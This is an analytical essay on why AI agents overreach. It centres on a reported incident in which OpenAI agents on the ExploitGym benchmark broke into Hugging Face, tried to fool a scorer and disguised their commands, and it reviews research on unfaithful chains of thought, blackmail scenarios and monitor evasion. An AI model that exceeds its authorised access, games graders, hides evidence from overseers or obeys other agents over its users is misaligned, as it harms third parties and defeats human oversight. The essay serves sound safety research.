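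The way incidents come to light probably also favours some explanations over others. Suppose agents attack a barrier for an hour on 500 occasions, and on 500 others copy a password that they never use. If companies notice 20% of the attacks but only 1% of the copied passwords, the public record will contain 100 attacks and 5 copied passwords. Persistence would then seem to explain nearly all overreach, even though half of it was precaution. This problem affects AISI's runs less, because staff reviewed all 122 after an alarm about one of them.

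Concealment could distort the record further. Agents both overreached and deceived in 25 of METR's 44 incidents, but none took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence. An agent that had done so would have been less likely to end up in the collection. In October 2026, METR called on developers to treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security, as AIs start to cover up evidence.

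Even well-documented incidents usually lack the most helpful record, the agent's chain of thought. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports, which rarely include it because companies may consider it sensitive. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to have complete transcripts, to rerun the models in similar situations, and to search the training data for related behaviour. A single incident provides no comparison, but by rerunning a model, researchers could remove the obstacle or correct the instruction and see whether the agent still took the access. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI agreed to let METR assess its models' behaviour.

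## What reasons did the agents in the Hugging Face incident give?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly wrote that they wanted to find out how the test they were taking would score them. Many also hoped to find something useful there without knowing what it might be. These reasons are on record because OpenAI let outside researchers read the agents' chains of thought. Most incident records don't include chains of thought.

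In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of skill at attacking software. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting a specific weakness in a target program. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages. Within four hours, according to METR, they could produce the right flag for any task without attacking its target. They thought the scorer would reject flags produced this way, so they spent the next few days looking for ways to fool it. On 11 July, hundreds of them entered Hugging Face's internal systems as part of this search, and about 700 took part in all. A large share of the agents stopped running early the next day, for reasons the researchers don't know, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

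### How the researchers read the transcripts

METR investigated the incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and chain of thought. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI described as highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers had other agents, also running on GPT-5.6 Sol, do most of the reading.

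These AI readers made errors, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR is concerned that the readers' summaries may be too charitable about the agents' reasoning. If so, the findings would be biased towards explanations in which the agents deliberate. OpenAI allowed METR to print only thirty passages of raw reasoning, so METR paraphrases many of the others.

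The sample is also biased, because the researchers collected transcripts from agents that had used the message board. Any agent that reported an impossible task and stopped would be missing. The transcripts can therefore show what agents wrote as they joined in, but not how many others in the same position stopped.

### The reasons for joining

An AI reader sorted the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour for joining, on the morning of 11 July. An agent could give more than one reason.

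| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or other agents' trajectories | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The counts add up to 367, or between three and four reasons per agent, and at least 86 agents must have had both of the first two. METR did not have time to check the sorting carefully. The reader also picked a main reason for each agent, which was understanding the scorer or getting its source code for about 60% of agents and finding solutions or trajectories for about 30%. METR considers these two hard to tell apart, since an agent might want another agent's trajectory for reasons other than copying a solution.

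Zvi Mowshowitz's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* quotes an account in which Hugging Face described the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat, after the agent inferred that the company might host the benchmark's solutions. The transcripts partly support this account. Most agents said they were interested in solutions or trajectories, but the board already had a way to produce flags and lacked a way to get them past the scorer.

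The first two reasons and resetting the target fit score-directed reasoning best. Resetting belongs here because some agents had built easier versions of their target programs and hoped to swap them in. Infrastructure, credentials and exploration are closer to precaution, since an agent could want them without an immediate use. But an agent that mentioned credentials once could count towards the 66 as much as one that spent hours collecting them, so the figure doesn't show that two thirds of the agents acted as a precaution.

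Reasons for joining an attack may also differ from reasons for starting one. The agent that had founded the main message board started the search for Hugging Face credentials. It had noticed a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar test, thought the data might be useful, and asked whether anyone could log in. Many of the later agents had much less specific aims.

### Evidence of a persistence habit

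ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three researchers, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, that the overwhelming majority of agents active on the board had impossible tasks. These agents, like the one with the spreadsheet, had no permitted way to pass.

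Many agents had no clear idea of how breaking into Hugging Face would help them. One that went on to coordinate much of the attack hoped to find records of earlier attempts at its own task. It wrote that "even if all failed, logs could have novel exploration" and that it had plenty of budget left. Such a long shot can be a reasonable choice, even though it looks like the agent is trying whatever comes next. For an agent that otherwise expects to fail, has time to spare and gives no weight to the harm it does, even a one-in-a-hundred chance of finding something useful is worth taking.

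Another agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This fits both accounts. On the habit account, the agent would have continued even without these reasons. But a score-directed agent would also have them, because if the task can't be done by permitted means, the agent can pass only by forbidden ones, and it is more likely to find one when hundreds of other agents are working on the same problem. The acknowledgment does show that the agent had noticed the limit.

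The timing of the attack is harder to explain as a simple habit of persistence. The agents had working credentials for Hugging Face from the morning of 10 July. Early the next day, when one agent showed that it could read files on the company's servers, only about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part. Participation then rose to over 90% as agents dropped other projects to join. Only an obstacle would trigger such a habit, and these agents were responding to an opportunity. They had been stuck for a long time, though, so a habit of trying the newest option could also have drawn them in.

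Some agents' behavior after Hugging Face shut them out resembles the test in which a drive is down for two minutes. According to METR's paraphrase, one agent received an error, guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. Another found that a login had expired, considered making a new one and also decided to wait. An agent with a strong habit of pressing on would likely have looked for another way in. But these are isolated examples, and on the same day other agents went back to attacking OpenAI's own systems and obtained administrator credentials there.

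### Reasoning about an unknown scorer

The agents were interested in the scorer because they believed it would check each transcript to confirm that the agent had used the intended weakness. They had concluded this from reading the paper that introduced ExploitGym. An agent that had seen its flag by the other method called itself "poisoned", because it expected to fail even if it later captured the flag properly. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

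An agent can reason carefully from a mistaken belief. Each agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it had one chance and could not learn from the result. Information about the scorer was useful only before submission, which gave the agents a reason to look for it first. As in the database example, they might face a demand that they could meet only by preparing in advance.

This makes the attack look partly like precaution, because the agents were unsure what they would have to do and took access without knowing whether it would help. But their uncertainty was about what would earn a pass, and the instructions had already told them to use only the intended weakness. Their main aim is therefore better described as getting a passing score, with precaution as one of the means.

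The agents' attempts to hide what they had done also suggest that they were pursuing a score. At least 20% of them expressed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, and at least 96 transcripts contain commands that the agent had disguised, apparently as small tests. In the cases METR saw, the agents always said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, and they rarely wrote about hiding anything from people. However, they showed no interest in altering their chains of thought, which doesn't fit this explanation, because a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too. METR isn't sure why they showed no interest, but suggests that training may have taught them not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning.

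Only one case comes close to outcome devaluation, the test of whether an agent stops seeking access that has become useless. An agent coordinating several projects hoped Hugging Face's systems were running the ExploitGym targets, so that it could replace them with easier ones. It thought this unlikely and sent other agents to check. They found no connection, and the coordinator then seemed to lose interest in the attack. This is what we would expect if the agent wanted access for a particular use. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may have stopped because it ran out of budget.

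The agents showed the clearest signs of precaution when they worked on shared resources. They built up better internet access for general use, and one reasoned, in METR's paraphrase, that generic capabilities could be useful to its peers. They were getting this access before anyone had a definite need for it, and for a group, whereas the precaution account usually concerns an agent preparing for its own task.

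### An agent that estimated the odds

One agent, which called itself 49903, devised a way for agents to send information about the scorer back to the board as their runs ended. Near the end of its own run, it had a more ambitious version ready that would also have tested a new way to cheat. But it put the evidence for the flag it already had at over 90% and estimated that the new cheat would help only in the remaining cases, less than 5%. It put the risk of spoiling its submission at "maybe >20%". It concluded "Don't" and removed the setup minutes before submitting.

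If a pass is worth 1, the new cheat would have raised the agent's expected score by less than 0.05, by the agent's own estimates. A 20% risk of losing its 90% chance of passing would have lowered that score by about 0.18. The agent decided not to try the cheat. A rule of trying every remaining option would have led it to go ahead, so its decision is evidence against the crudest form of the habit account.

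In the same passage, the agent compared two ways of cheating by their chances of success, which doesn't support the idea that it was weighing what it was allowed to do. Its figures were rough, since it had put the risk at over 10% a moment earlier, and it seems to have given little weight to the information it would have sent to the other agents. This is also only one case out of about 1,300, and an AI reader would be more likely to pick it out because it is striking. Whether estimates like these determine what an agent does, or only accompany it, is a separate question.

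### Knowing that the attack was off limits

METR checked samples of 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that the agents understood they were doing something unintended. The agents often wrote that they were. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The researchers found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the task. These findings are strong evidence against the explanation that the agents misunderstood their limits.

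Some agents, however, treated the message board as an authority. They had developed a system of holds and vetoes to keep out of each other's way. One agent that had obtained further credentials reasoned, in METR's paraphrase, that no hold was in force and the board didn't prohibit using the credentials outside Hugging Face, so it was apparently free to see what they gave access to. A quarter of the agents in the table had joined at least partly because of an assignment from another agent or a division of labour. An agent might treat instructions from other agents as a kind of permission even when it knew that its user had authorised none of this.

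A few agents held back on ethical grounds. One decided that another agent's uploads to Hugging Face were malicious and stayed out of the attack. Another could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and chose not to, though it kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the board for consent to email the owner of a restricted dataset and request access. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the third agent complied. These last two agents were already working from a sandbox that agents had broken into.

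In the worked example on precaution, r stood for the weight an agent gives to the limit and to the risk of being stopped. For the agent that stayed out, r was large enough to decide the outcome. For most of the others, it seems to have been too small to change anything but details, since METR found that ethical concerns only rarely limited what agents did. The few cases in which they did fit poorly with a habit that ignores what is allowed. But the habit account could still be right about the majority, and an agent that notices a limit and carries on is hard to distinguish from one that never gave the limit any weight.

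A search of all the transcripts found only 3 to 6 agents that considered alerting humans to what was going on, and none did. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Another wrote, "We can notify? No user." Cotra pointed out to Patel that the agents had full internet access by then and could have sent an email.

In well under 1% of the transcripts did an agent consider asking permission. The agents had good grounds to expect a refusal, which may give a careful agent a reason not to ask, but an agent that decides against asking should first have considered it. The agents compared ways of cheating in great detail, but they don't seem to have weighed these against telling someone that the task was impossible.

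### Risking a pass for other agents

Several of the agents' projects depended on experiments that could ruin the run of the agent carrying them out. In some, an agent disabled its own target program to see whether an easier version would replace it. If none did, the agent could not finish its task. In others, an agent arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after the agent had submitted and stopped running. METR paraphrases one agent as reasoning that it wouldn't see the results itself but that it would be altruistic to help.

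A simple habit of completing tasks doesn't explain this, because an agent with that habit should keep working on its own task for as long as it can and avoid anything that might end its run. Precaution and score-seeking also have trouble explaining it, because the agent won't reach the later stage it would be preparing for and is giving up its chance of a score.

The agents often had little to lose, which helps explain their behaviour. Recruiters looked for volunteers that had almost used up their budgets, and many volunteers thought they were poisoned. One agent with a very large budget left worried that it would forfeit its chance, but decided, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another tried for two hours to put off an experiment it had promised to run. An agent pressing it to keep its promise argued that doing so would not lower its score and would save hundreds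 of others. The reluctant agent wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, then apparently went ahead. By contrast, 49903, which thought its flag was probably good, declined to take the risk.

Training might also have taught the agents to cooperate. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned to work with other agents in some settings, although the investigation did not examine this. Before it attempted the delay, the reluctant volunteer had written, "We should obey collective." That could be concern for others, but it could equally be an agent following other agents' instructions as it would a user's. In that case, the agent would still be acting out of habit, but the habit would be doing its part in a team rather than finishing its own task.

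Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood who took no part in the investigation, told Gizmodo that the degree of altruism surprised him and that he would not have expected it a year earlier. But altruism's role in the attack is easy to overstate, since only 21 of the 100 agents in the table gave helping others as a reason for joining.

### Cotra's interpretation

In the interview, Patel contrasted two ways training might have shaped the agents. It could have left them with an urge to do something, such as get onto the internet, much as a smoker wants a cigarette. Or it could have produced agents that understand there is a grader and work out how to fool it. Cotra said the first kind of behaviour was "like a tic" and argued that the agents showed both kinds.

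She said that some pieces of the plan were probably tics. OpenAI's account of its training suggests that the company had rewarded some attempts to break out of sandboxes, and perhaps the use of improvised message boards, which would explain why the agents were so eager to join one. But she said that the whole plan "could not possibly have been reinforced directly in training", because the agents had never attacked Hugging Face during training or had time for projects of this length. She concluded that they must have combined what they had learned with a general ability to plan. She compared them to people, who have instincts from evolution and can also set out to become senators.

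She also thought the agents' plans depended on what they had read. If the paper had said that people check the results, she expected the agents would have started an equally ambitious effort to fool those people.

This is a convincing argument against explaining the incident by tics alone. It is less helpful for deciding between habit and precaution, because a trained habit of persistence can also lead an agent to plan. An agent might reason for days about how to get past a scorer because training left it unable to treat a failed task as finished. Cotra's description is consistent with this, since she says the agents had learned to be very persistent even at tasks that look impossible.

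Her other main claim, which bears more directly on precaution, is that the agents did many things for "broad, opportunistic, instrumental convergence-type reasons", to increase their capabilities and freedom of action, and not because they had a specific story about how each step would help them cheat. She finds these motives much more worrying than those behind the reward hacks of six months earlier. The 66 agents interested in infrastructure or credentials support her claim, as does the work on internet access. But the shared projects that METR describes all served the aim of passing the test. They are good evidence that agents will gather general-purpose resources for a task, but little evidence about whether the agents would want such resources without one.

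### Dissenting readings

Breunig (2026), in *Models Are Designed to Persist, Reason, and Coordinate*, finds the agents' conduct much less surprising. Companies have deliberately built models that keep trying, divide up work, write instructions for other agents, and follow the ones they receive, because these qualities make better coding agents. Breunig was surprised by the channel the agents found, but not by what they did with it. Breunig's account explains the agents' cooperation without assuming any loyalty to a group. It doesn't explain why the agents were so concerned with the scorer, or why one dropped a plan after estimating its odds, so it is best read as an account of where the agents' abilities came from.

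Before METR published its findings, ndurner's blog post *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t* called the incident reward hacking and stressed that the models had not chosen their goal. The transcripts partly support the second claim. The agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had given them, but they chose many intermediate goals themselves, including the attack on Hugging Face.

Patel described three successive "AI civilisations" with secret messages and acts of self-sacrifice. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, calls this framing anthropomorphic and says that OpenAI encouraged it. Cotra accepts that the agents' drives are alien in many ways, but she thinks it would be silly not to say they had goals, since they held several hypotheses about the scorer, tested them and kept backup plans. Her argument supports talk of goals better than talk of sacrifice, because an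 agent that expects to fail and has little budget left is giving up very little, whatever words it uses.

### What the researchers could not test

The researchers could not question or rerun the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

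Cotra suspects that the tasks being impossible mattered more than their being about hacking. She mentions an OpenAI agent that also broke out of its sandbox and cheated on an impossible biology task. But she says researchers would have to repeat the whole test with different impossible tasks to be sure.

A rerun could also separate the explanations. The experimenters could leave the agents' belief about the scorer unchanged but convince them that Hugging Face held nothing about the scorer, the targets or earlier attempts. Agents that were thinking about their score would then have no reason to break in, but agents that were persisting out of habit might still do it. If some broke in only to collect credentials in case they needed them later, that would be clearer evidence of precaution than anything in the transcripts.

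## Do the reasons an agent states cause what it does?

The reasons an agent states sometimes cause what it does. Experiments have found that some sentences in a model's chain of thought change what it does next, while removing others has almost no effect on its decision. No published experiment seems to have tested sentences about keeping access for later, although these are the best evidence that agents take access as a precaution.

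### One sentence, several possible causes

Suppose the library agent is sending overdue notices with an ordinary login when it finds the administrator's login in the shared folder. It writes "This credential may be useful later" and copies the login.

The sentence the agent wrote may have caused the act. A language model generates each word based on all the text so far, including its own, so a written thought can affect what it does next. If the sentence did cause the act, the agent would have left the login alone had it not happened to write it.

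Or the sentence may justify an act the agent already favoured. Perhaps training has inclined it to copy any login it finds, but its instructions reserve this one for the head librarian. It would then write a reason that makes copying look reasonable, and if that reason weren't available, it would find another.

The agent's stated reason may also accompany the act without causing it. If successful attempts in training often included both copying a login and mentioning its later use, the model may have learned to do both without either depending on the other.

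The transcript would be identical in all these cases. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to change something.

| What led the agent to copy the login | If it doesn't write the sentence | If it knows the login is cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| The written sentence | Leaves the login | Leaves the login |
| An existing inclination, which the sentence justifies | Copies it, giving another reason | Copies it, giving another reason |
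| A habit, which the sentence accompanies | Copies it | Copies it |
| An unwritten judgement that it may need the login | Copies it | Leaves the login |

In the last row, the sentence also only accompanies the act, but the agent really is taking a precaution. A model does a great deal of computation before each word, and in that computation it may have judged that the login could prove useful. The sentence is then an accurate report of that judgement but has no effect on the act. The precaution account can still be right in this case, provided that the judgement caused the act.

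Researchers call a chain of thought faithful to the degree that it describes what produced the behaviour. The sentence in the last row is faithful, unlike the one that accompanies a habit.

### How often models leave out what influenced them

To measure faithfulness, researchers need to already know something that influenced the model's answer. One method is to add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model then chooses B much more often, the hint influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

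In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested whether models disclose their use of six kinds of hint. The models did so in well under 20% of cases, according to a summary in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026). Outcome-based reinforcement learning made their reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. Models also carried out reward hacks without mentioning them, even though nobody had trained the models to get past a monitor.

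The agents that Baker and colleagues (2025) studied were much more open about their intentions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recounts that one of OpenAI's agents wrote out a plan to cheat in an evaluation by skipping the tests of its code. A second model could look for such plans by reading the chains of thought. But when Baker and colleagues trained agents strongly against such reasoning, for instance by penalising thoughts about reward hacking, the agents kept cheating and learned to leave the intention out of their chains of thought.

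The two findings are compatible if models write down mainly what they need to. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) concludes that models often reveal hacks that take many steps and much exploration, but frequently don't mention more direct ones. A model can use a hinted answer without writing about it, whereas an agent working on a problem for days has to keep notes.

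This is a reason to trust the Hugging Face transcripts more than most, since the attack took a lot of planning. It is also a reason to infer less from an agent's silence when it copies a password from a settings file, which takes a single step. However, an agent on a long task mostly has to write down its plan, such as which systems it has tried and what to try next. It could do that without recording why it wants to get in. A chain of thought may therefore be a poor guide to an agent's motives even when it is a good guide to its methods.

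### Reasoning that defends what training rewarded

A model can also reason at length towards a conclusion that its training already favoured. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained copies of a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, to have different tendencies. One copy learned to comply with harmful requests. Others learned to recommend the safer or riskier of two options, or the sooner or later of two payoffs. Howe and Carroll then gave each copy a "constitution", a list of principles that called for the opposite behaviour, and told it to reason through them.

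Over ten rounds of training, the models followed their constitutions less and less. In their reasoning, they increasingly misread the principles or played down inconvenient ones. In one case, the constitution called for the greatest long-term benefit, but the model recommended the immediate payoff, suggesting, "I may not even need it in a year." Like the library agent's sentence, this remark is about future need, but here training had rewarded the choice before the model gave the reason.

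Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning and distinguish it from unfaithfulness. A model might reason in a biased way and record it accurately, so a chain of thought could pass every test of faithfulness even if it consisted of excuses.

A persistence habit could produce precautionary language in the same way. If training has taught an agent to press on and its user has told it to stay within limits, the agent has a conflict much like the one in these experiments. It could reconcile the two by giving a reason such as "This credential may be useful later."

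The experiments show that this can happen in one small model, but not how common it is in the large models that run most agents. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once and report no error bars. In four of the five settings, they also had the model say which answer it thought was correct before working through the principles, which encourages it to defend a choice it has already made. When they simply told the models to follow the constitution, motivated reasoning still usually increased, though less smoothly. None of the tasks required a chain of thought, and they leave open whether tasks that do would produce less motivated reasoning.

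Motivated reasoning can mislead its readers. An untrained copy of the same small model caught some violations when it was given only a constitution and a final answer, but approved them when it was also given the reasoning. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made this mistake on at most 2 of about 60 examples. The AI readers that METR used on the Hugging Face transcripts were far more capable than the small model, but the agents whose reasoning they read were also far more capable than it.

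### Removing a sentence and running the model again

A more direct way to test whether a stated reason matters is to remove it and see what the model does. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Branches*, using a scenario in which a model works as a company's email assistant. The model reads that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him, and their chains of thought include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations".

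Macar and colleagues collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. They cut each chain just before a sentence, let the model continue from there, and repeated this 100 times for every sentence. A model can easily write the same idea again a few lines later, so they also kept cutting and resampling until the idea stayed away. They then compared the outcomes with and without it:

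importance = D_KL[p(A′) ‖ p(A)]

Here p(A) is the probability distribution over outcomes, from blackmail to acceptance, when the sentence is present, and p(A′) is the distribution when the idea appears nowhere in the chain. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ more.

Sentences about self-preservation had an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003. If blackmail would otherwise happen half the time, that corresponds to a change of roughly two to four percentage points. These sentences were also the easiest to remove, usually taking one to four attempts. Planning sentences, such as a proposal to email the executive about the affair, had more effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that the remarks about survival were mostly rationalisations and that the decision came from noticing the leverage and planning how to use it.

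They call this a null finding and don't claim it rules out self-preservation. The emails about the shutdown were still in the prompt, so a model could have responded to the threat without writing about it, as in the last row of the table. The result does show that a model can state an alarming motive in its chain of thought just before the act it would explain, and that the written sentence can have hardly any effect on that act. A remark about a useful credential might have just as little effect.

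A sentence can regularly come before an act and still have little effect on it. In a separate experiment, a model decided whether to interview job applicants, and the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a rejection 99% of the time. Its causal effect was tiny because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision. Similarly, "I'll use the administrator's login" would probably come before every use of that login, even if earlier reasoning had already determined the choice.

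Macar and colleagues also studied how a hint influences chains of thought that don't mention it. They chose 40 questions where a hint raised how often the model gave the hinted answer by at least ten percentage points. For each, they took a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and moved its opening sentences to a copy of the question with no hint. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual.

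They call this "nudged reasoning". The written steps did help produce the answer, but the hint influenced which steps the model took. The word "Wait", which often marks a second thought, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint. Training could nudge an agent in a similar way, by making it slightly less likely to recall an instruction or reconsider a plan. No single sentence in the transcript would then look like an excuse, and the agent's stated reasons would still be part of what caused its actions.

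### Evidence from inside the model

Besides reading the text, researchers can examine a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes each word. Some patterns in these activations, called features, tend to appear when the text concerns a particular idea. Researchers can strengthen or weaken a feature, which is called steering, and see whether the model behaves differently.

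In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic examines an agent that had to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. When the agent said it lacked the credentials to sign, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The agent then searched for credentials in increasingly intrusive ways. After each error, a feature that Anthropic links to persisting after failure became active, along with others linked to fallback methods and changing approach. Features linked to security risks were also active. Anthropic speculates that the model's desire to achieve the user's goal outweighed its assessment of the risk.

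The agent's active features look like persistence, but we can't tell from them whether it continued out of habit. An agent that had carefully decided to continue after a failure might have the same features active. Precaution was unlikely anyway, since the agent needed the credentials immediately.

Steering provides better evidence because it tests the activations' effects. When Anthropic moderately strengthened a feature for unsafe code, the agent more often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to continue. When Anthropic weakened the feature, the agent didn't consider the intrusive search and used ordinary means. How strongly the model represented the danger therefore affected whether it searched for credentials, which the simplest habit account wouldn't predict. But the feature was also active in the original run, and the agent didn't stop.

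Anthropic also took sessions in which an earlier version of the model had acted destructively, cut them off just before that point, and let the model continue. The model was less likely to act destructively when it deliberated in writing first, apparently because this made the risks more prominent. So written reasoning can affect what an agent does, although Jha and colleagues saw no such benefit when they set GPT-5 to think harder.

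In a related test, Anthropic had both the finished model and an earlier version, trained only to predict text, continue transcripts of various kinds of misconduct. The later training had increased cheating on tasks and overeager behaviour the most. Anthropic traced some behaviours to training data that had rewarded something very similar. This supports the view that training strengthens overreach, but it doesn't show whether the training strengthened a habit or a way of reasoning.

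An agent's activations sometimes suggest a different reason from the one it writes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes an agent whose rules forbade direct internet access. After a filter blocked it, the agent wrote, "Let me just try to see if the network is actually reachable", and sent a disguised request. Anthropic's tool for turning activations into short descriptions described the request as a deliberate trick to get past the filter. A reader could suspect this from the log alone, because checking a connection doesn't require disguising the request.

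In another case, an agent seems to have been mistaken about what it had permission to do, and its written reasoning didn't show this. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a policy blocked the agent's attempt to delete rows from a live database. The agent wrote down two options, using a workaround or handing the operation back to the user, and chose the workaround. Descriptions of its activations just before this suggested that it believed the user had approved the deletion, though the user hadn't. Someone with only the log and the chain of thought would probably have attributed the workaround to persistence.

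Anthropic warns that the tool can make things up, and that a description shows only that the model associates its situation with an idea, not that it is reasoning about that idea or acting on it. The AI investigators that found these cases were looking for mismatches, largely in transcripts already flagged as concerning, so the cases don't show how common mismatches are. The investigators were also Claude models, and *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out, about an earlier model, that evaluators from the same family may agree because they share assumptions.

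### What a missing reason shows

If models can leave out what influenced them, a transcript without precautionary language doesn't establish that the agent acted from habit. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to search a collection of papers exhaustively, and it stopped after a single search. The descriptions of its activations referred to running out of tokens, although it had 2.43 million left. The agent never mentioned running out. If a mistaken worry about this can influence an agent without appearing in its text, so could the thought that a login may be useful later.

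The same applies to thoughts about a score. In some of the coding tasks used to train a version of Mythos 5, Anthropic found many signs that the model was aware of a grader, though it almost never mentioned one. Most of these suggested only that the model expected to be graded, but some suggested that it was choosing actions to satisfy the grader.

An agent's failure to state a precautionary reason can be weak evidence that it had none. Suppose, hypothetically, that half the agents that copy a login do so as a precaution and half out of habit. The precautionary agents say that the login may be useful later in 20% of cases, and the others say so in 2%. Seeing this remark in a transcript would raise the probability of precaution from 50% to 91%, while not seeing it would lower the probability only to 45%.

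The remark is strong evidence here only because agents acting from habit rarely make it. Nobody knows the true rates for any model, but if those agents used the remark as a justification 15% of the time, it would raise the probability of precaution to only 57%. Unfaithful reasoning therefore weakens the best evidence for precaution without providing evidence for trained persistence.

Chains of thought may also be becoming less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a reader is less able to detect misbehaviour from its reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that monitorability differs from faithfulness, because reasoning can appear faithful but still be hard to monitor if it omits important factors.

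OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests that told it to, but OpenAI's standard evaluations also showed a decrease in incriminating information, according to a passage from Astra's system card quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*. So if a reason is missing from one of Astra's transcripts, that is weaker evidence that Astra didn't have that reason than the same omission would be for Sol.

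OpenAI reports that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope, and that in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the flagging system relied on reading the model's reasoning, though, some of that drop could come from Astra writing less of its reasoning down.

Future models may do more of their reasoning outside text. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm at Astra's use of "looped" Transformers. They mainly feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps, rather than that it had made Astra itself harder to monitor.

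### Resampling an agent's reasons for taking access

The method that Macar and colleagues used on blackmail could test whether the library agent's stated reason causes it to copy the login. The experimenter would start with the condition that best separates precaution from habit, in which some records may be locked and both logins work. She would collect runs in which the agent writes that the login may be useful later and then copies it. She would need to save the state of the files and the database at each step, because the agent can't resume from an earlier step if the system has since changed.

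She would then go back to the point just before the sentence and generate two sets of continuations, keeping the sentence in one and resampling in the other until the idea did not reappear. If the agent copied the login in 70% of the first set and 25% of the second, the written thought would be causing much of the copying. For comparison, she should also remove an unrelated sentence from the same runs, in case any cut changes the agent's behaviour.

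If the rate hardly fell, the agent might be acting from habit, or it might have judged, independently of the sentence, that it could need the login. To find out which, she would return to the same point and have the database report that no records are locked. An agent that had been taking a precaution should now copy the login much less often, whether or not it had written down its reason, while an agent acting from habit should copy it about as often as before. An agent aiming for a high score might also stop copying it, so she would still need to vary what the grader could see.

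The new information should come from the database. The experimenter could instead write "I won't need this login" into the agent's reasoning, but the results would be hard to interpret, since an agent that ignored the sentence might only be treating it as out of place. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences to discourage blackmail, the effects were close to zero. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely.

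With 100 continuations of each kind from a single run, the experimenter couldn't reliably detect a difference smaller than about 13 percentage points. Using twenty runs would lower this to about 3 points, or somewhat more because continuations of the same run tend to resemble one another, but would take 4,000 continuations for the first comparison alone. She could save time by stopping each continuation when the agent copied the login or the folder closed.

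Outside researchers could run this test on open models, whose full reasoning they can read and continue. To test the agents in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could start with the few that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, because it has deactivated the model the others ran on.

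## Does the precaution account credit agents with too much thought?

The precaution account requires only that an agent would act differently if it learned that the access was useless. It would credit agents with too much thought if it also required them to deliberate before every login. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether animals act with this kind of sensitivity to results, and their experiments suggest how to test for it in agents.

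### Morgan's dog

The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had a dog that opened the garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan had watched it lift the latch by accident and slowly learn to repeat the movement, but a passer-by might have thought that it understood latches. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes the rule Morgan proposed in 1894, now called Morgan's canon, that nobody should explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would account for it.

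Morgan's canon seems to favour habit as the explanation for why the agent used the shop's administrator password. The log is consistent with both habit and precaution, and trying whatever is available seems to require a lower faculty than foreseeing what a repair may need.

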